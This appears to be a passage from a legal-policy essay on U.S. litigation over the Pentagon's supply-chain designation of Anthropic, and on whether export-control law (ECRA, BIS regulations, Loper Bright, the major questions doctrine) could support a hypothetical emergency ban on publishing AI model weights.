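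On August 27, Lin gave Anthropic summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on nearly all its claims. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He dated it Monday, March 2, one business day after Hegseth's instruction, and Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. The government cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court let officials reconsider an immigration policy even though their preferred result was already known. But those officials had spent six weeks on the question. Lin inferred that Michael had written his memorandum to justify a decision Hegseth had already made.

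An agency with six days before a release would also have to write its reasons quickly, so the order of events matters more than the speed. If testers reported the danger on Monday and the Secretary decided on Wednesday, the announced release date would explain the hurry. But the agency would have roughly the same problem as Hegseth if the Secretary announced a ban on Monday and asked the testers for support on Tuesday, because it would be seeking evidence for a decision it had already made.

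Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic answered with sworn statements that a deployed model does not change on its own, that the company cannot access or shut down a model on the Pentagon's systems, and that the Pentagon tests every new version before using it. The government offered no evidence against these statements.

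A judge reviewing an agency's decision would not usually consider such statements, because the agency did not have them when it decided. Lin admitted one as background because the government's record contained nothing on how the technology worked. If an agency leaves the technical explanation out of its record, the judge may learn about AI from the developer's experts instead.

### Missing steps and harmless error

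Before making a designation, Hegseth had to find in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", and he did write that. He also had to tell the relevant congressional committees which measures he had considered and why they would not work, but his six identical letters to Congress included neither. Lin found nothing in the file to suggest that anyone had considered an alternative, so she treated the written finding as boilerplate. One obvious alternative was to use ordinary procurement procedures to stop buying Claude, which Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with.

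The Pentagon's regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He explained that reorganizations in 2025 had given his office responsibility for AI supply-chain risks. But he did not claim that the intelligence under secretary was unavailable or that anyone had amended the regulations.

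The government argued that these mistakes were harmless because Hegseth was committed to his course. Under the APA, courts must consider whether an error caused prejudice, but in the Ninth Circuit an agency's error is harmless only if it clearly had no bearing on the procedure or the decision. Lin replied that Hegseth might still have changed his mind with better information, and that nobody can know what Congress would have done with a proper explanation.

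This is a demanding standard, and it seems right for the missing discussion of alternatives, since that discussion could easily have changed the result. It is more debatable for the wrong official's signature, because an intelligence under secretary who knew what Hegseth wanted might have signed the same four pages. But if courts accepted that argument, a strong-willed Secretary could ignore any safeguard by showing that nothing would have changed his mind.

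### Reasons that changed in court

On March 17, Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In another sworn statement a week later, he omitted that claim and discussed only the risk from future updates. By the summer, the government was arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a new version, and that Anthropic's access to deployed models was not the Pentagon's true concern.

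The government's conduct did not fit its explanation either. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its Mythos model. Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. She considered Michael's email even though it was not in the official file, because a court can look outside the file when a challenger shows signs of bad faith by the agency.

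Anthropic won its First Amendment claim on the same evidence. Michael had written that the risk increased when the company began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it.

Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic, which he announced in a social media post, failed more simply, because the government conceded that no statute authorized it. Its lawyers argued that the post had no legal effect, but the judge treated it as a final decision that Anthropic could challenge, since Hegseth had declared it effective immediately and nobody had withdrawn it. A court could likewise review a ban on open weights that an official announces in a social media post.

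### Due process before a security designation

The Fifth Amendment's Due Process Clause generally requires the government to give people notice and a chance to respond before taking their liberty or property, but the government can postpone both in an emergency.

The D.C. Circuit had applied this to a security designation nine days before the California ruling. Congress requires the Pentagon to publish a list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States. The Secretary put Hesai, a maker of laser sensors for cars, on the list in January 2024. That October, after Hesai sued, he removed it and immediately relisted it on new grounds and evidence. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) held for a unanimous court that Hesai had a protected interest because the label hurt its reputation and made it ineligible for certain federal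 contracts and grants. The Secretary therefore had to show Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it reply, at least in writing, before making a final decision.

The government argued that a company given notice might hide its ties to Beijing, for instance by moving assets into new entities. Garcia accepted that such a danger can justify acting before giving notice, but only if the government shows a "particularized" need. The Secretary had not explained why Hesai would do this, and Hesai already knew it was a target. Garcia contrasted the case with *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974), where officials seized a yacht without warning because the people holding it could have sailed it away, hidden it or destroyed it.

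Hesai did not have to prove that its reply would have changed the decision. But it gained little in practice, because the court left the 2024 designation in place while the Secretary corrected the procedure. By then he had also put the company on his 2026 list.

Lin followed *Hesai* and found no urgency in Anthropic's case. The Pentagon decided when to install each new version of Claude, so it could have waited for the company's reply before using one. Advance notice would also have let Anthropic quickly correct the mistake about its access to deployed models. Unlike the D.C. Circuit, Lin cancelled the designation. She noted that Hegseth's errors were substantive as well as procedural, and that the government had shown no harm from more than five months under her earlier injunction. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

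### The claim Anthropic lost, and the ruling in Washington

Anthropic also argued that the President had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin rejected this ultra vires claim because the company had cited several contracting statutes only in passing, and because exceeding a statute does not in itself violate the Constitution. Anthropic also lost its claims against a few agencies that had not carried out the President's instruction, and part of its case against others that had taken only interim steps.

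The government had appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which paused the appeal at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled in the company's other case. By early December, news outlets had reported no separate appeal of the August judgment.

The case in Washington concerned a designation under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic lost 2–1 on September 25. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, found that the Pentagon "had ample support for its conclusion" that keeping Claude in its systems created a risk the statute covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also found no constitutional violation. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November.

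Differences between the two statutes explain some of the conflict. Section 3252 refers to sabotage by an "adversary", while the 2018 Act refers to "any person", so under the 2018 Act the government did not have to treat an American company as an enemy. The judges also disagreed about how much uncertainty the government may act on. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the argument in May, Katsas said the model might still be unpredictable and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Judge Henderson, who later dissented, called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of malice. Lin had answered the black-box argument by noting that it applies equally to every other AI company's models.

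Lin has the stronger argument here. If unpredictability alone were enough, the government could designate any AI developer it fell out with. The trade group CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in the case, also worries in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling makes "supply chain risk" much broader. Still, an appeals court's decision carries more weight than a trial court's, and an agency defending a weights rule in Washington would certainly cite the D.C. Circuit's. The developer's best reply is that the Pentagon was choosing software for its own systems, and a government has much more freedom to choose its suppliers than to tell a company what it may publish.

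### What carries over to a rule on weights

The California decision is a useful guide to the domestic version of the example rule, because the APA applies to both. But Hegseth was punishing one named company that had criticized him, while the example rule binds every developer above a computing threshold. Nothing in the example suggests that officials want to silence anyone. A developer would therefore need its own evidence of a bad motive, such as emails in which officials discuss helping its competitors.

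| Claim | Result in California | Domestic version | Export version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary reasons or pretext, under the APA | Anthropic won | Available | Barred by ECRA |
| Skipped procedure, under the APA | Anthropic won | Available | Barred by ECRA |
| Retaliation for speech | Anthropic won | Needs evidence of motive | Needs evidence of motive |
| Due process | Anthropic won | Weak against the rule, stronger against a licence refusal | The same |
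| Ultra vires | Anthropic lost | Rarely needed | Available, but very hard to win |

The bar on APA claims matters most for pretext arguments. The export version of the rule would formally rest on the danger of weights reaching foreigners, even if officials mainly feared an attack by someone in the United States. In an ordinary APA suit, a developer could plausibly argue from that mismatch that the stated reason was a pretext. Under ECRA, the developer could use the same evidence only to support a constitutional claim, and concealing a worry about domestic hackers does not by itself violate the Constitution.

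Due process still applies under ECRA, but it gives little protection against a general rule. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the Supreme Court required a hearing for landowners whom a city charged individually for paving a street. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), it required no hearing when Colorado raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 percent. The Court reasoned that when a rule affects many people alike, they have to protect themselves through politics.

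A developer could argue that the example rule in effect targets one company, since officials wrote it in response to one test of one model. The argument would be fairly strong if only two or three developers had models above the threshold. The government would probably win by answering that the rule applies to anyone who crosses the threshold, including developers the government doesn't know about.

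The developer's position improves once BIS refuses it a licence or sends it an is-informed letter, because that is a decision about one company's model. The developer would cite *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), in which the President had ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up four wind farm projects in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that because the company owned the projects, it should first have had a chance to see and rebut the unclassified evidence. A developer also owns its model. The government would reply that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations, a principle the Supreme Court applied to tea imports in *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904). That reply works for a sale to a foreign customer, but less well for an order that also prevents publication at home.

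The government would have a much stronger claim of urgency than it had against Hesai or Anthropic. Like the yacht, finished weights can be moved quickly, and a developer that learns of a coming ban can put them out of reach in an afternoon. But a developer that gave officials early access and announced its release date is not obviously planning to do that. BIS could send it the unclassified test results, ask it to delay the release for a few days, and invite a written reply. If the developer refused to wait, BIS would have the particularized reason that *Hesai* requires. If BIS thinks even asking is too risky, it could order a short freeze and hear the developer's side within days.

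### The record a hurried rule would need

An agency with six days should start with the evaluation. Its file should identify the exact version of the model and describe the tasks, the number of attempts, the success rate and how much help people gave. The testers should also try the model with its safeguards removed, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove them. They should record failures as well as successes. A court will probably defer to experts who say the results are worrying but incomplete, but it will be much less deferential if a developer later finds that the agency left out an appendix containing failed runs.

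The agency then needs to run the same tests on the strongest models whose weights are already public, including Chinese ones, with the same tools and number of attempts, to measure how much danger this release would add. The ban achieves little if a public model succeeds in 6 of 10 test networks and the new one in 7, but the case for it is strong if the public model succeeds in none. The agency should also estimate how soon public models will catch up, because if that takes two months, the last four months of a 180-day ban are hard to justify.

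The agency's explanation should address contrary evidence openly. BIS concluded in January 2025 that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks, and a developer would cite that conclusion against any agency. Under *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), an agency that changes its own policy has to acknowledge the change, and it needs a fuller explanation if the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings. A different agency issuing the domestic version would not be reversing its own view, but it would be unwise to ignore BIS's conclusion. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by another Commerce office, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, also weighed the benefits and risks and advised against restricting open weights at that time. The new test results are a good answer to this evidence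 if they are as clear as officials think.

The agency must show that it considered alternatives before it decided. The obvious ones are an order against the single developer, a voluntary delay, early access for companies that defend networks, a 30-day ban instead of a 180-day one, and a threshold based on test performance instead of computing power. One paragraph on each would probably be enough if it gave a specific reason for rejecting that alternative, such as the developer's written refusal to delay or an estimate of how long hospitals need to patch their systems. The official named in the statute should read those paragraphs and sign the decision before anyone announces it.

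## Reading the statute without deference to the agency

A rule that Congress never authorized is unlawful, even if the agency has good evidence and careful reasons for it. Until 2024, *Chevron* deference gave agencies an advantage in disputes over what Congress had authorized. They have lost that advantage in ordinary APA suits, but it is less clear whether they have lost it for export controls.

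### Chevron's two steps and what replaced them

*Chevron* (1984) concerned the phrase "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. EPA let states treat all the polluting equipment in a plant as a single source, so a company could change one machine without a new permit if the plant's total emissions did not rise. The Supreme Court first asked whether Congress had settled the precise question. If it had, courts had to apply Congress's answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, courts had to accept, at a second step, any permissible reading by the agency, even if the judges would have read the statute differently. EPA won at the second step.

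The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Chief Justice Roberts relied on Section 706 of the APA, which requires the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". That section requires courts to defer to agencies on policy and facts but sets no similar standard for questions of law. A judge must therefore find the best reading of the statute rather than accept one that is merely permissible. Roberts thought deference made least sense when the unclear words concern the agency's own power, which is what a developer and BIS would be arguing about.

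Courts may still respect an agency's reading of a statute, depending on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is. A reading that the agency adopted when the statute was new and has held ever since is especially useful. The agency's view can also matter when Congress has given it discretion, either by telling it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The court then decides how far that discretion extends and checks that the agency reasoned sensibly within it.

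The decision left some questions open. In *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (2026), Mulvey, one of the fishermen's lawyers, and Pepson ask whether "independent judgment" is the same as de novo review, in which a court decides a question afresh. The difference is probably small in practice, since a judge who decides afresh can still find an agency's explanation convincing. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), for example, the Supreme Court read the federal gun statute for itself, treated the government's past practice as evidence of its meaning, and upheld a rule covering kits for making guns at home.

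Courts have also interpreted national security statutes for themselves since 2024. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports does not include tariffs, although the President had declared an emergency. Judge Lin decided for herself what "adversary" meant in the supply-chain statute that the Pentagon used against Anthropic. A court reviewing the domestic version of the example rule would probably also interpret the underlying statute for itself.

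### What "appropriate controls" leaves to BIS

50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1) requires the Secretary of Commerce to "establish appropriate controls" on emerging technologies, and to use interim controls "as appropriate". This wording helps the government after *Loper Bright*, because a court would probably let BIS decide whether to require a licence for every country or only a few, how strictly to review applications, and whether to start with a letter.

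But "appropriate" describes the controls, which the same sentence limits to the "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of technology that the agencies have identified. Nothing in the sentence lets BIS decide what those terms mean. (An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a foreign country, so the term doesn't cover publication inside the United States.) So although BIS has a good deal of discretion over how to control exports, it has very little over what counts as an export.

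Cremean writes that Congress deliberately drafted ECRA broadly to leave room for expansive agency interpretation. That argument would have been strong for BIS under *Chevron*, but it is weaker now because the Court held in *Loper Bright* that ambiguity does not by itself give the agency authority to resolve the question. The government has to point to words that delegate the particular choice it made.

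The government can still win where Congress has delegated a choice to the agency. In September 2025, the Second Circuit upheld a penalty of nearly $47 million against Verizon for breaking confidentiality rules. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a group that campaigns against broad agency power, the court first read the statute independently and then found that Congress had left some discretion to the FCC. Verizon also argued that it had a right to a jury, but that argument does not affect this point.

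Even a word as broad as "appropriate" limits an agency's discretion. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled against EPA because the agency had decided that regulating power plants was "appropriate and necessary" without considering the cost. A developer could argue that a control is not appropriate if comparable weights are already available abroad, particularly since section 4817 requires the agencies to consider whether controls would limit a technology's spread. That argument is sensible, but ECRA blocks the ordinary suit in which a developer would make it.

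### Whether posting weights is an export

ECRA defines "export" to include sending an item out of the United States in any manner. When someone in Berlin downloads weights from an American server, the weights leave the country. BIS has long treated making software available for download abroad as an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A developer could argue that the person in Berlin was the exporter, but a judge is unlikely to accept this from a company that posted the file for people everywhere to download. BIS's reading is the more natural one, and its practice has been consistent.

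It is less clear whether weights are "technology" or "software". The EAR define technology roughly as information necessary to develop, produce or use something, and software as programs. BIS treated weights as technology by listing them under ECCN 4E091, where the E stands for technology (software entries use D). That classification lasted less than two years and was never enforced, so it carries little weight as a settled view. The distinction hardly matters for an open-weight release, because sending either technology or software abroad is an export. It could matter under section 4817, which covers "technologies", although BIS has already used that section for chip design software.

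### The exclusion for published material

The developer's main argument comes from BIS's own regulations. Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, technology and software fall outside the EAR once someone has made them available to the public without restricting further distribution. Posting on a public website is one of the listed ways to do this. An open-weight release fits the description well, at least if the licence lets people redistribute the weights freely.

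Under this wording, weights are published once the developer "has" made them available, so they are still subject to the EAR just before the upload. BIS could therefore argue that the first upload exports a controlled item, and that only later copies are not subject to the EAR.

The developer's reading is better. If the first posting needed a licence, the exclusion would protect everyone except the person who publishes. The same section also protects authors who send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a foreign journal's editors intending to publish it, which would make no sense if the exclusion began only after publication. BIS's older guidance also supports this reading. In a supplement in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), under a section on technology that "has been or will be published", BIS told researchers they didn't need a licence where the transaction itself would make the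 work public.

This problem is serious for an is-informed letter, which cannot amend a regulation, but smaller for a rule, because BIS can rewrite section 734.7 in the same document. BIS itself chose to exclude published material, and ECRA's general power over exports contains no express exclusion for it. BIS's *Part 734* states that the regulations show how far BIS has exercised its legal authority but do not define the limits of that authority.

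BIS has already made two exceptions to the exclusion:

- **Encryption software.** When President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to Commerce's list in 1996, the ordinary guidance on published material did not apply to it. Even now, a printed book of encryption source code is outside the EAR, while the same code on a disk can remain inside. BIS also wrote a special definition under which posting the code online counts as an export unless the publisher takes precautions against foreign downloads.
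- **Files for making guns.** This is section 734.7(c), the provision that Commerce added in 2020.

The encryption exception is the better known precedent, but it only partly helps BIS. It shows that BIS can treat published code as an export, but also that BIS largely stopped doing so. After the court fights of the 1990s, BIS relaxed the rules until most people could publish encryption source code once they had emailed the government its location. Since 2021, the email has been necessary only for non-standard cryptography.

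The gun exception resembles a weights rule more closely because it concerns a file that a machine uses directly to do something dangerous. But it applies only to files for listed firearms and their main parts, while the example rule covers every model above 10^26 operations, including ones that nobody has shown to be dangerous.

To make the export version work, BIS would have to do roughly the following in one document:

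1. Put the covered weights in the temporary 0Y521 category, because they no longer have a control entry of their own. Items without an entry need a licence only for certain countries, users and uses.
2. Require a licence to send them to any country.
3. Add a paragraph to section 734.7 saying that covered weights remain subject to the EAR after someone publishes them, and that posting them on a public site counts as an export.

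If BIS left out the third step, the developer would have a strong defence based on the text of the regulations. BIS would also have to decide how to treat people who download the weights after an unlawful release. If published weights remain controlled, an American researcher who emails a copy to a colleague in Canada is also exporting them. BIS could avoid much of this problem by applying the new paragraph only to the first release.

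A developer could still argue that ECRA does not allow the amendment. Akin Gump described ECRA as codifying long-standing BIS policies, and the exclusion for published material was one of them. On this view, Congress adopted a system for controlling trade and never gave BIS a general power to stop publication. The government would reply that the encryption exception was also long-standing when Congress passed ECRA in 2018, so Congress knew that BIS sometimes controlled published code and left BIS free to continue.

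The government probably has the stronger argument on the ordinary meaning of the text. Mark and Scher concluded in 2025 that no agency could restrict the publication of open weights without a new law. That conclusion fits the current regulations, but it seems too strong if BIS is willing to amend them. The harder objections are constitutional, or concern how clearly Congress must authorize an agency to exercise a power this large.

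### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

The June 2026 letter to Anthropic depended on a broader theory, because users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 never received the weights. They sent text to Anthropic's servers and got text back. Commerce had to show that this exchange either sent the model abroad or "released" it to a foreign person in the United States.

Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives such technology or code in a spoken or written exchange. The Harvard Law Review essay on the letter argues that using a chatbot involves neither. It relies on the preamble to BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), where BIS explained that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release and that "potential access" to technology isn't a release.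 A Fable user sees the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or source code.

BIS's cloud guidance of 2009 and 2014 supports the same conclusion. According to Wiley's alert on the November 2026 rule, BIS also said in several opinions that a company does not export software by hosting it in the United States for foreign users, as long as they cannot download it or receive any code, licence key or controlled technology.

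*Loper Bright* makes this history more useful to a developer, because courts respect consistent agency views and BIS consistently held that remote use is not an export. The definition of "release" has changed. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) counted any visual inspection of American equipment and facilities by foreign nationals, whether or not it revealed anything. But a remote user does not inspect the equipment, so the older wording would not help Commerce much. BIS's guidance also counts against a developer that wants to publish weights, because it always depended on users being unable to download the software.

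One way the government can respond is by pointing to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough queries can transfer a model's abilities, Commerce can argue that providing access amounts to transferring the technology gradually.

The Harvard essay responds by comparing chatbots to object code, the form of a program that computers run and people can't easily read. Skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. If the possibility of laborious extraction doesn't make such a transfer an export, it is hard to see why it should make giving access to a chatbot one.

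This comparison is good but not decisive. Distillation can be much cheaper than training a model from scratch, and companies have reported it happening at scale. However, it copies a model's behaviour without revealing the weights, and it takes many queries. The risk of distillation might justify limits on bulk access by unverified customers, but it does not make answering one question from a Canadian lawyer an export of the model.

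Rozenshtein suggests another theory, in which the controlled technology is the model's output. If the output explains how to build a cyberattack tool that the EAR control, it may be information "necessary" for the tool's development. Sending it to a foreign user would then be an export, regardless of whether anyone released the model.

This theory is more convincing than treating all access as a release, but it covers much less, because most answers have nothing to do with controlled items. The Harvard essay points out that the letter to Anthropic restricted the models themselves and named no controlled item that their outputs might help someone build. Rozenshtein accepts that a ban on all foreign access would need the further justification that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers. The theory also does not support the example rule, because once people have downloaded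 the weights, they produce the outputs on their own computers and the developer sends them nothing more.

In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign remote access to controlled US technology. Rozenshtein infers from the bill that existing law does not cover remote access, because otherwise the House would not have needed it. The inference is reasonable but fairly weak. Legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt, and a House vote in 2026 is poor evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. The Supreme Court has called later legislative history a "hazardous" basis for interpreting an earlier law.

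BIS's November 2026 rule is better evidence. In it, BIS dealt with remote access to chips by requiring licences for hardware shipments, which suggests that it saw at least some legal risk in simply declaring remote use an export. BIS may be changing its mind, though, because Morrison Foerster reports that it also makes "contestable" claims in the rule about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements.

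One kind of deference survived *Loper Bright*. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court held that judges should sometimes accept an agency's reading of its own regulation. This could matter here because "release" and "published" are terms in BIS's regulations. But the regulation must be genuinely ambiguous, and the reading must reflect the agency's considered judgment and not take people by surprise. BIS would have difficulty meeting those conditions with a reading that first appears in a letter on a Friday evening, after 17 years of contrary guidance.

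### The limit on informational materials

If the government used IEEPA instead of ECRA, it would face an express limit. Section 1702(b)(3) of title 50 denies the President power to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials. The limit applies regardless of format, and the section's examples include publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news feeds. There are exceptions, including for some material that the government controls under its export or espionage laws.

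The limit has stopped the Commerce Department before. In September 2020, Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked a ban on new TikTok downloads that Commerce had issued under IEEPA. He thought the ban would probably restrict, at least indirectly, the videos and other material people share through the app. The limit applied despite the government's national security concerns.

Legion LegalTech argued in its lawsuit that the limit covered Fable, but that argument may be stronger for published weights than for a hosted model. The Treasury Department's sanctions rules typically protect only material that was complete before the transaction. Finished weights meet that condition, but a chatbot creates its next answer only after the user asks for it.

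The government would answer that people download weights to run them, much as they would any other program. Treasury's rules for Iran exclude exports of software subject to the EAR from the protection. Before 2024, a court might have accepted that exclusion as a reasonable reading of the statute. A court must now decide for itself whether Congress meant to leave software out, and the statute does not expressly exclude it.

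A developer could reply that researchers also study weights to learn how models work, and that a CD-ROM can hold programs as well as text. But most of the listed examples are things people read, watch or listen to, and a file of billions of numbers does not obviously belong with them, so a court could reasonably rule either way.

BIS can avoid the limit by relying on its general power under ECRA, but Treasury would find it harder to avoid in a sanctions order against a foreign open-weight developer.

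### Whether Loper Bright applies when the APA does not

*Loper Bright* interprets Section 706, and ECRA exempts export rules from that section. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) describes the holding as a ruling that *Chevron* violated Section 706. The government can therefore argue that the decision does not directly apply to an export rule.

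*Chevron* does not necessarily survive for export controls just because Congress exempted them from Section 706. Roberts began his opinion with the Constitution, which gives judges the job of deciding cases, and with *Marbury v. Madison*, the 1803 case in which the Court said that interpreting the law is the judiciary's duty. He described Section 706 as writing down an existing tradition. A developer would argue that the tradition still applies where Congress has removed the section, because judges exercised independent judgment long before the APA existed. The developer is probably right on this point, and nothing in ECRA requires a court to accept BIS's reading of the statute.

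The developer could win the argument about what the statute means and still lose the case. In an ultra vires suit, a court asks only whether the agency clearly exceeded its power. A judge could decide independently that hosted access is not an export, yet leave the order in force because BIS's contrary reading was at least arguable. The result would be much the same as under *Chevron*, and may be worse for the developer, because BIS does not have to show that its reading is reasonable in the sense *Chevron* required.

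The D.C. Circuit set out its strict approach to ECRA in 2022, before *Loper Bright*. A developer could ask the court to reconsider, but the Supreme Court was just as strict in the Texas nuclear waste case, a year after *Loper Bright*.

### Why the ordinary reading returns when the government seeks a penalty

If a developer publishes weights and the government prosecutes, the government must prove that the weights were subject to the EAR and that posting them was an export. Because the developer is defending itself, it doesn't need a right to sue under the APA, and it doesn't have to show that BIS clearly exceeded its authority. The developer committed no crime if the best reading of ECRA doesn't cover what it did.

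Judges give the government's reading little weight in criminal cases. The Supreme Court said in *Abramski v. United States* (2014) that courts, not the government, should interpret criminal laws. If a criminal law is still seriously ambiguous after a court has used every other interpretive tool, the rule of lenity requires the court to prefer the defendant's reading. A developer could therefore lose a lawsuit against BIS because a word in ECRA is unclear, yet avoid conviction because of the same word.

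Civil penalties are less certain, because ECRA does not make clear what kind of court review follows the agency hearing. But if the developer refused to pay, the government would normally have to sue to collect. The developer could then cite *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a case about fax advertising. The Supreme Court held that a trial court in an enforcement case must interpret the statute for itself and is not bound by the agency's reading, unless Congress has said otherwise.

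The government would respond that the Court relied partly on Section 703 of the APA, which ECRA also makes inapplicable. The developer has the better argument, because the Court treated independent interpretation as the default even where a statute sent direct challenges to a different court. Congress has occasionally stopped defendants from disputing a regulation, as it did for price controls in the Second World War. The Supreme Court allowed that in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), but the statute in that case, unlike ECRA, expressly barred defendants from disputing the regulation and gave companies another court in which to object.

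A defendant in a hosted-access case could also argue that it lacked fair notice, because BIS had told companies for years that remote use was not an export. A developer that uploaded weights after reading the example rule would not have that argument, and it would have to risk prison terms for its staff to get a judge's ordinary reading of the statute. Anthropic complied within hours, and most companies would probably do the same, so BIS can rely on a doubtful interpretation for a long time before any court has to decide whether it is correct.

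## Whether control of model release is a major question

BIS has a good argument that posting weights online is an export in the ordinary sense of ECRA. A court could agree and still rule against BIS, because under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a very large power must point to clear authorization from Congress. The doctrine changes the result only where the agency would otherwise win, so it may be the developer's best statutory argument against the export version of the example rule.

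### How courts recognize a major question

The Supreme Court stated the doctrine in general terms in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022). The Clean Air Act let EPA set limits for power plants using the "best system of emission reduction". EPA decided that the best system was to move electricity generation away from coal across the country. The Court accepted that the wording could be read that broadly but required clearer authorization from Congress. According to Route Fifty's *Supreme Court Deals a Major Blow to the EPA, and All Federal Agencies* (2022), Chief Justice Roberts called the provision a rarely used gap filler and said EPA was adopting a programme that Congress had "conspicuously declined to enact itself".

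Justice Gorsuch listed four warning signs in a separate opinion in that case, and Justice Kavanaugh used much the same list in 2026:

- The agency has found a new power in an old, general statute.
- The agency has never read the statute this way before, or has denied having the power.
- The subject is outside the agency's usual work.
- The agency relies on vague words or a minor provision.

No single sign is decisive. The power must also have vast economic or political significance, but the Court has not set a numerical threshold for this. The standard is far higher than the one for a major rule under the Congressional Review Act, so OIRA could classify the example rule as major without making it a major question.

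### Emergency measures in the Supreme Court

In March 2020, Congress imposed a 120-day ban on evictions from homes with certain kinds of federal support. When that ban expired, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) imposed its own, covering all rental homes nationwide. It relied on a 1944 statute that authorizes rules "necessary" to stop disease spreading between states and mentions measures such as fumigation and pest extermination. Officials had mostly used the statute for quarantines and for banning animals that carry disease, such as small turtles.

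In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the Supreme Court let a ruling against the CDC's eviction ban take effect. The ban covered at least 80% of the country, including between 6 and 17 million tenants at risk of eviction. As a rough measure of the ban's economic impact, the Court used the nearly $50 billion Congress had provided in rental assistance. The Court objected that the government's reading of the statute had no obvious limit, and asked whether it would let the CDC order free grocery deliveries or free high-speed internet.

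Justice Breyer pointed out in dissent that the latest order would end on October 3 and applied only in counties with high transmission. He added that the statute allowed quarantines, which are arguably harsher than a limit on evictions, but he did not persuade the majority.

The time limit had helped the government earlier, though. In June 2021 the Court left a previous version of the ban in force. Justice Kavanaugh, who cast the deciding vote, thought the ban was unlawful but let it stand because it had only a few weeks to run. The CDC let it expire on July 31, reimposed it three days later, and lost in court before the end of August. By then the CDC's ban had lasted almost a year, and Congress had authorized only one month of it. This is a discouraging precedent for a developer facing a 180-day rule.

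The example rule resembles a 2021 vaccine rule even more closely. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, can issue an emergency standard without taking comments if workers face a grave danger. It then has six months to replace the standard with an ordinary rule. OSHA used this power to make employers with 100 or more workers require either vaccination or masks and regular tests. The rule covered about 84 million people. In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked it by six votes to three, noting that OSHA had never adopted a broad public health rule of this kind in its half century.

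On the same day, the Court voted 5–4 to uphold the vaccine requirement for workers at health facilities that receive Medicare and Medicaid money (Somin 2022). The statute behind that rule didn't mention vaccines either. But the health department regularly set safety conditions for those facilities, whereas OSHA was using its power over workplaces to address a danger that people faced everywhere. Under these two decisions, an emergency rule with very large effects can survive on general statutory wording if it resembles what the agency normally does, which is useful to BIS.

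In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the Education Secretary's power to "waive or modify" student loan rules during a national emergency did not allow him to cancel about $430 billion of debt. The Court rejected the government's argument that emergency statutes exist to let officials respond to unforeseen events.

### The split over emergency tariffs

The government made the emergency argument again in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then relied on IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every country. Six justices held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, but they disagreed about the role of the major questions doctrine.

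All six justices in the majority joined the part of Roberts's opinion about the ordinary meaning of the text. IEEPA lists nine things the President may do to foreign transactions, including blocking and prohibiting them, but raising revenue is not one of them. The government could not find another statute in which the power to "regulate" includes the power to tax.

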